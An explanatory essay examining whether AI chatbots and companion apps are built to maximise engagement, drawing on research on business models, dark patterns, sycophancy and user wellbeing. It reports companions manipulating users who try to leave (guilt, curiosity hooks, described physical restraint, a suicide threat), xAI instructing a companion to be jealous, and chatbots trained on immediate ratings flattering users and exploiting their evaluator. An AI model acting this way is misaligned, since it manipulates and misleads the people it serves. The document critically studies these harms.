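This defence is strongest where users can judge an answer when they rate it. Someone who runs a spreadsheet formula knows at once whether it worked. But someone who asks whether to leave her job, or whether a business plan is sound, may not know for months if the answer was right, and she is also more likely to be hoping for a particular one. Approval tends to be least reliable on questions like these. However, a company that responds by training its model only to avoid flattery may make it needlessly discouraging, and users' ratings are one way to detect that.

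## Do AI companies have the same incentives and use the same techniques?

A game company that keeps a player for another hour gets more time to sell her something. An AI company may lose money when a user stays for another hour, because every answer uses computing power. Whether it still wants the user to stay depends largely on how it charges.

### How AI companies make money

A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same from a customer who sends ten messages a month as from one who sends a thousand. But it needs both to renew, and a customer with a daily habit is presumably less likely to cancel.

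Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. A light user sends 300 messages a month and stays for 10 months. A heavy user sends 1,500 a month and stays for 25 months because the habit keeps her subscribed. The table shows the company's total earnings from each user after computing costs. The last row is for a free chatbot that carries advertising.

| | Light user | Heavy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 subscription, each message costs 1 cent | $170 | $125 |
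| $20 subscription, each message costs 0.2 cents | $194 | $425 |
| Free, each message earns 0.5 cents from advertising and costs 0.2 cents | $9 | $112.50 |

The light user is worth more to a subscription company when messages are expensive to serve, but the heavy user is worth more than twice as much as the light one when messages are cheap. The company's incentives therefore become more like a game company's as computing gets cheaper. With advertising, the heavy user is worth 12.5 times as much as the light one, because she sees more advertisements each month and stays longer. These numbers are invented, and a company would have no reason to want heavy users if they were no more likely to renew than light users.

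A flat price does protect customers from runaway spending. The most devoted subscriber pays the same as everyone else on her plan, whereas a few mobile game players have spent tens of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI now combines several of these business models. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and wants them to help cover its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Only users on the free and Go plans see them, according to Jiemian News's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告业务扩展至26个新国家和地区，已有逾10万广告商投放* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August and lists other income from subscriptions, sales to companies and usage-based charges. By late October, the advertisements had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according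 to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year from advertising is about $1 per user. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Advertising therefore still gives OpenAI a fairly weak reason to prolong any one person's conversations, though that reason will strengthen if the advertising business keeps growing.

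Advertisers also care about what people are discussing. OpenAI offers them access to people comparing products and deciding what to buy, and someone asking about running shoes is probably worth more to them than someone talking for hours about a break-up. OpenAI may therefore gain more from attracting shopping questions than from making chats longer. One exception is a format, shown in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), that displays products while ChatGPT generates an image, so people who make more images could see more advertisements.

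Anthropic and Google sell subscriptions to Claude and Gemini. AI companies also charge businesses by usage, so extra use brings in extra money. But these customers see the bill and have good reason to keep it down.

Elon Musk's company xAI limits free use of its chatbot Grok. Subscribers to its SuperGrok plans get longer conversations and more access to AI companions, according to *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews products for children. About 1.9 million of Grok's 117 million users (1.6%) pay for SuperGrok, according to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*, which reports figures tied to a stock market filing. That share would look normal for a free-to-play game. The usage limit works rather like the lives in a puzzle game, since a user who reaches it can wait or pay. Even a company that sells flat subscriptions can therefore gain by making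 its free users want more than the limit allows.

The companion apps are closest to games. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, report that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising and sold premium extras, while Character.AI and Replika sold extras without advertising. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. All five sold subscriptions and an in-app currency, so users could spend more than the subscription price. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

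Companion apps are still a tiny business compared with games. Rauh and colleagues cite a report that the apps were on track to bring in $120 million in 2025, about 0.15% of what mobile games brought in through the app stores.

### Training a companion on engagement

Chai Research has published the clearest account of a company training a chatbot to keep people talking. Irvine and colleagues used 50 million partial conversations from Chai's app, along with records of whether the user kept talking or pressed a button to get a different reply, and sometimes how many stars she gave. They trained a small reward model on these signals and used it to pick the best of four drafts of each reply. The chatbot itself was trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

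In one 30-day test, separate groups of new users got chatbots with different versions of the reward model, and a comparison group got a chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
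| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have returned on day 30, about 13% did so with the combined model.

The model that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much. This is mildly encouraging because it gives a companion company that looks a month ahead some reason to send replies people are happy with, and not only ones that are hard to leave unanswered. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the people who came back were better off.

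Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of rated messages got the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking perfect ones. Approval and engagement were clearly different targets here, even though both were measured among the same users of the same app.

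Computing costs also limited how many drafts Chai generated for each reply. Sending the best of 16 drafts made conversations about 14% longer than sending the best of four, but generating them would have cost four times as much, so the team stayed with four. The chatbot in these tests was a small model from 2021. A reward model can only choose among the drafts it gets, and companies can now generate far better ones.

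### What companions say when people try to leave

De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. People chatting with a companion may announce that they are leaving, which players closing a puzzle game don't do. To see how often this happens, the researchers searched real conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Such phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share was over half in the longest conversations.

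They then tested six apps, collecting 200 goodbyes from each. The apps and their replies were real, but the users weren't. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four short exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out." Two of them read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?");
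- hinting at something she will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing");
- claiming that her departure will hurt the companion ("I exist solely for you, remember?");
- pressing her to answer a question;
- carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye;
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing her arm.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. It produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so a company can evidently make a companion that doesn't manipulate users who want to leave.

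The audit can't establish that the other five companies designed these replies to hold on to users. Chai, the only one of the five known to have trained on engagement, had the lowest rate. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and people who write a jealous boyfriend may want him to object when they leave. A model that learned from fiction might also produce such replies without anyone asking for them. Whatever the cause, each company could have tested for these replies and removed them.

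De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on those in the apps. People could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one such exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

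| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the real apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
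| Claim of hurt | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The remaining 3% of them ignored the goodbye, which the experiment didn't test.)

The most effective hook raised the number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is large partly because almost nobody says anything after a polite farewell. The hook kept people for about 80 seconds longer. In another experiment, it worked equally well whether people had been chatting for five minutes or 15.

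The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics tended to make them angry enough to argue. They didn't stay out of enjoyment. Guilt made no measurable difference, though it might after months with the same companion. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant answered a companion's pleas with "You have been more than enough."

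These participants were real people, but they were doing a paid task and said goodbye because the study told them to. Their intention to quit was a reaction to reading a single exchange, and nobody measured whether users of a real app leave over such messages.

Still, the last column shows that people who got possessive messages said they would be more likely to quit and to warn others, so a company that tracks retention might drop those messages. But the hint, which held people longest, didn't significantly increase their intention to quit, complain or sue. An ordinary A/B test would probably favour it, so we can't rely on companies' fear of losing customers to make them remove it.

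Studies of real relationships are smaller but suggest that some companions behave like this outside the laboratory. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions kept prompting users to continue, said they needed care, and pushed for more intense relationships. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities, including people who had already posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is.

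### Features borrowed from games

The apps that Rauh and colleagues examined use many of the techniques of free-to-play games. The team followed a script in each app, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, while two researchers noted what they saw.

Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. All three also gave the user's relationship with each character a score or level, and higher levels unlocked things such as more intimacy. Linky and Paradot rewarded users for switching on notifications. Linky also had leaderboards, slot-machine games and random draws for cards of varying rarity, the clearest case of a loot box in a companion app. It displayed its daily rewards on its subscription sales page, so anyone collecting a reward was likely to see the offer.

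Grok's companions have similar features. In tests that ended in January 2026, Common Sense Media found that users could unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a streak. Talking to the companion and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue a conversation or a sexual scene.

Together these features make a compulsion loop in which the prompt appears to come from someone who cares about the user. Replika's users can buy things for their companion, which then expresses pleasure, whereas a player who buys a sword in a game is unlikely to feel that anyone is grateful. When Rauh and colleagues told the apps they were going to unsubscribe, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", and Replika's companion asked why they wanted to cancel. Someone cancelling a game or newspaper subscription usually faces a few tiresome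 screens, but someone cancelling a companion app may also feel that she is abandoning somebody.

Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps, but the total depends on what they chose to count. They disagreed, for example, about whether to include rewards for inviting friends. The study also covers only a new user's first days, and each farewell is a single message. It shows that these features exist but doesn't measure how much they increase use or spending. The companies could measure that with A/B tests, and some presumably have.

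### Do assistants do it too?

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of general-purpose models. It sent 660 prompts, designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of the 14 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged the answers, and human experts checked samples. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the answers, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Such judges may favour models from their own company. When looking for bias towards a company's own products, the Gemini judge was more lenient on Gemini models than the other two judges were.

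One of the six categories is "user retention", which the judges found in 77% of the relevant answers. An answer counted if the chatbot tried to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. That is narrower than trying to stop people leaving. Each test was one prompt and one answer, so Kran and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone stayed longer.

The results are also hard to explain by business models alone. Llama 3 70B had the highest rate in this category, at 97%, and Mistral 7B had 93%. Both are open models that people can run on their own computers, and their makers earn nothing directly from those chats. Friendly overstatement may come mostly from the human writing that models learn from, or from training on what raters like, so a company can end up with a chatbot that acts like a friend without wanting longer conversations.

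All 14 models are now old, and Kran and colleagues tested them without the hidden instructions that companies add to their own chatbots. Those instructions can matter a lot, as xAI's companions show.

### What companies say and what they measure

OpenAI has said that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. xAI seems to have had a different aim. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post report, cites two people familiar with the company who said Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. The measure records precisely how long people spend talking to Grok.

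The reporters also obtained instructions from Grok's website. xAI had told its companion Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users. It told another companion to offer a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. xAI didn't respond to the newspaper's questions. The account of the meetings depends on anonymous sources, but the newspaper verified the instructions. They show that xAI deliberately asked for the kind of behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in other apps.

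Reporting on OpenAI's internal goals is mostly about how many people use ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* (Palazzolo and Drew) reports that OpenAI's leaders had hoped ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it had reached about 910 million. Early in 2026, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

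These goals don't contradict OpenAI's statement, because a company can want a billion people to open its product each week without wanting any of them to stay long. But a company that aims for more weekly users has an incentive to bring people back, and a user who returns from habit or attachment counts as much as one who returns with a tax question.

OpenAI also reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and presents this as a sign that they are finding more uses for ChatGPT. That is a reasonable interpretation, particularly as they also try more of its features. But a game company would see the same kind of rise if its players were getting hooked. (If the figure leaves out people who quit, some of the rise may simply come from light users dropping out.)

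Outsiders could judge OpenAI's statement better if they knew what the company does when its goals conflict. In April 2025 it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that users had seemed to like in its A/B test. This is some evidence that OpenAI will give up good test results, but it acted after a public outcry. A list of changes that raised use but that OpenAI rejected before anyone complained would be more convincing.

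## Are people worse off when an AI is built to please or hold them?

To find out whether a chatbot leaves people worse off, someone has to ask them, preferably weeks later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who used a different chatbot or none. A company can count how many messages people send after saying goodbye, but that doesn't measure this. Researchers have now made such comparisons with several thousand people. Flattering advice makes people surer that they are in the right, and it may leave them slightly less satisfied with the people around them. Nobody has shown that a few weeks with a pleasing chatbot harms the average user's mood or mental health.

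### Advice that people like

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the writer in every post, but the models approved of the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

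Three experiments tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read an answer that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a live chatbot. The table shows how approving answers, compared with disapproving ones, changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

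| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was much smaller for real quarrels, where average willingness to do this fell by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

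People preferred the approving chatbot. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair, even when it was only repeating their own view. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings, or judged it by how many users returned, would therefore choose the version that made people less willing to apologise.

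The experiments measured intentions straight after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with anyone. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in the live chat, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The comparison chatbot also criticised what people had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

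### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral version of a chatbot by having a second model remove any approving language from the chatbot's answers. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to use this version, a sycophantic one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

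At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so a typical person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed worse by comparison. The sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on people's general mood or intellectual humility.

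The drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. They had also chosen topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that flattery would matter more than in most conversations. On the other hand, three weeks is short, and the chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The two teams asked different questions, but this result suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot.

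Studies agree more about what people like. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than the default version and two sycophantic ones, but their confidence in their opinions rose by a similar amount with every version. People can evidently prefer flattery even when it changes their confidence no more than a blunter answer would.

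### Wanting more and liking it less

Robinson and Berridge's theory that people can want something more while liking it less was about drugs, but researchers have also tested it on chatbot users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults chatted with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

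The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that makes it act like a friend who jokes, claims to have feelings and shows interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the chatbot, from very cold to very warm. They randomly assigned people to a version and to discussing either personal matters or politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

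| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended, whole month | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after the month | No clear difference |

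The warm chatbots lost most of their advantage. About half of the loss came from people tiring of them, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones more. Companies usually collect ratings after single exchanges, when warmth is most appealing, so those ratings will overstate how much users would prefer a warm chatbot after a month.

Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Attachment and enjoyment therefore diverged. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without depending on it.

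Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About 25% would show that pattern if everyone's ratings drifted at random, so the figure alone isn't alarming. The difference between versions is better evidence. The pattern appeared in about one more person for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and in one more for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political ones with a cold chatbot.

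People enjoyed the moderately warm chatbot most and also became most attached to it, while they liked the warmest version less. The median model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the level people enjoyed most, and models had been getting warmer each year. A company that tested only for enjoyment might therefore choose a level of warmth close to the one that creates the most attachment.

None of this measurably changed people's health over the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

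### People who use chatbots heavily

Most participants in these trials talked to the AI about as much as the researchers asked them to. Some people choose to talk to it much more, and they tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to tell whether the chatbot causes their loneliness.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

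People used ChatGPT for longer with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The voice didn't obviously harm them. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely than those with text (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) and less emotionally dependent on it (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale). But because the voice itself made people talk for longer, comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm that the extra time did.

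Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot beyond the minimum. Those who spent more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the difference, because someone whose partner leaves in the second week may well be lonelier in the fourth and also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could be due to the season or the holidays.

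Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, divided the same participants into tenths by how long they used ChatGPT. Socialising fell and dependence rose most clearly among the heaviest users. In the top tenth, the most common assignment was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, so design probably influences who becomes a heavy user. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently.

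OpenAI also let the team analyse real use of ChatGPT. Automated classifiers searched over three million conversations for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support, without any person reading the conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never showed a given sign, but a few showed it in more than half their conversations. This kind of use is therefore concentrated in a small group, as spending is in many games.

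The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intense or personal use had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. However, the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from others and turned to the app. The links are also very weak. For people whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, continued use was linked to later well-being only 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower.

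### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate for ordinary users. In a given week, about 0.15% of them show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, in about 0.03% of all messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. (The figure in that headline is a separate estimate that happens to be the same size.)

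Something this rare is difficult to count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, 800,000 of the 1.2 million people it counted would not be especially attached. It could also miss many people who are. The weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If most of them are new each time, the total over a year would be far higher.

Attachment to an AI isn't necessarily harmful, and OpenAI has published how its models respond to attached users but not how those users fare over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on a test of conversations about emotional reliance rose from 0.51 to 0.98 (out of 1) between the August and October 2025 versions of the model. The answers improved a lot, but the test doesn't measure whether any user became less reliant.

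### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Many people turn to AI companions because they are lonely, and talking to one often helps for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), whose lead author, De Freitas, also led the study of farewells, had people chat with a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about a fifth on average during a session. It also declined gradually over the week, although the study's daily check-ins may have felt caring in themselves. Sessions brought less relief as the week went on, perhaps partly because people were already less lonely when they began each one.

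The relief seems to come from the companionship and not just from having something to do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. In another study, however, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

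There is little sign that the benefit lasts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used Replika for three weeks with people who played word games, and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. In the British trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation but not their health after a month.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes AI companions will cure loneliness, but the short-term relief still has some value. Someone who can't sleep at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, so a study that compares a companion with a willing human partner doesn't reflect the options she has.

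### Two weeks without AI

Most of these trials compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without any. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Few participants were looking for companionship, as about 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity and only 3% of participants' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

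Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to make a typical member less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although its members had gone back to using AI. Their mood and general well-being hadn't changed, and they hadn't worked any less.

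This small harm doesn't seem to depend on the AI flattering people or trying to keep them talking. A person might get a good recipe from ChatGPT and so not ring her mother. She would rate the answer highly, probably with good reason, but neither her rating nor her use of the app would show that she hadn't made the call.

The result has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned $80, while those who gave it up for one day earned less than $6. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the estimates stayed similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. They also found that people who had had their accounts for longer gained more from stopping, but people who used AI for longer each day did not. If time with a chatbot directly caused loneliness, we would expect the heaviest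 daily users to gain the most, so this is a reason to be careful with the correlations between heavy use and loneliness.

### Stronger experiments than for games, but shorter ones

Researchers have tested how design features affect people more directly in chatbots than in games. They have randomly varied chatbots' agreement, warmth and voice, then asked people how they were doing. Nobody has published a similar test of a streak or an energy timer. The best experiment on games, which used Japanese console lotteries, measured only the effect of getting a console.

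Those lotteries reduced psychological distress by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.1. The best experiment on games suggests that having them does people some good, while the best one on assistants suggests that giving them up has a small social benefit. The results are hard to compare because the lotteries took place during a pandemic and the researchers measured different outcomes.

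The AI trials are also much shorter than the period over which harm might develop. None exposed people to a chatbot for more than about four weeks, and the only study that lasted a year wasn't an experiment. Participants were mostly paid volunteers who talked to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to, so they poorly represent people who choose to open a companion app every night.

Outside researchers also have much less company data on chatbots than on games. Seven game publishers gave researchers play logs for nearly 39,000 people, whereas the main study of real ChatGPT conversations comes from OpenAI and its partners at MIT. Other researchers depend on users who volunteer their own records.

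Access matters because these trials are too small to detect serious harm to a few people. If a sycophantic chatbot lowered the well-being of one user in 20 by a full standard deviation and affected no one else, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. A trial with 340 people in each group, about the size of the three-week study of sycophancy, can reliably detect only average effects of about 0.2 or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 would take more than 6,000 people per group. That would be very expensive for academics, but OpenAI could survey that many people after an A/B test, since the two groups together would be fewer than one in 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

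## What would protect users of AI from the same pressures?

An AI company that surveyed its users weeks after an A/B test would still have to act on their answers, for example by using them in training or refusing to release a version that does badly. Several governments have also begun to intervene.

### Feedback after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she has read it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by showing raters the consequences first. Waiting for real consequences would take too long, and giving people bad advice on purpose would be unethical, so they used a language model to simulate the consequences. A simulated user reads the chatbot's advice and makes a decision, the simulator predicts the outcome, and the user then rates the advice. The simulator doesn't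 see the conversation, so the chatbot can't change the predicted outcome by making a product sound better than it is.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A chatbot praises a television that has only a 10% chance of having 8K, which leaves her 95% sure that it does. If she rates the advice immediately, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so she rates the sales talk above an honest answer that leads her to buy nothing. With hindsight, the purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the honest answer gets the higher rating.

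The simulator can be wrong. If it put the chance at 30%, the purchase would be worth −0.4 and the honest answer would still score higher. At 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for pushing the television. The chatbot can't cause such errors, as Liang and colleagues point out, but it can learn to exploit them.

Researchers trained small open models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. As the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose but the results for shoppers got worse, until the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. Buyers later learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and could return it.

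| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that counted only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots.

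This is a good result in a setting that suits the method. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but a simulator that judged advice about leaving a job would have to predict the next few years of someone's life. On a general test of sycophancy, training with hindsight only reduced the rate from 68.5% to 66.7%. The method also requires more computing, because the company has to simulate a decision and its result for each conversation.

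A company could game the regret figure by making its chatbot talk every shopper out of buying. There would be no returns, and the chatbot's average value of 0 would beat the −0.16 in the table. Hindsight also doesn't protect Bob, who came to love the conspiracy theories he once hated, because by the time he gives his rating he is glad the system converted him.

### Asking people later

A company with real users could ask them, a month after a test, whether they wish they had used the chatbot less or whether they would take its advice again. Suppose 5% of users regret how they used the current version and 6% regret how they used a new one. To detect this difference reliably, the company would need about 8,000 answers per version, or 160,000 invitations if one person in 20 replies. A company the size of OpenAI could easily manage that, although it would have to delay its decision on the new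 version by a month.

To measure how many people regret using a chatbot, a survey would have to invite former users as well as current ones. If 100 out of 1,000 users regret using it and 60 of those have left, a survey of the remaining 940 will find that about 4% regret it, when the true figure is 10%. A company that wanted a flattering result could get one by surveying only current users, without asking any misleading questions.

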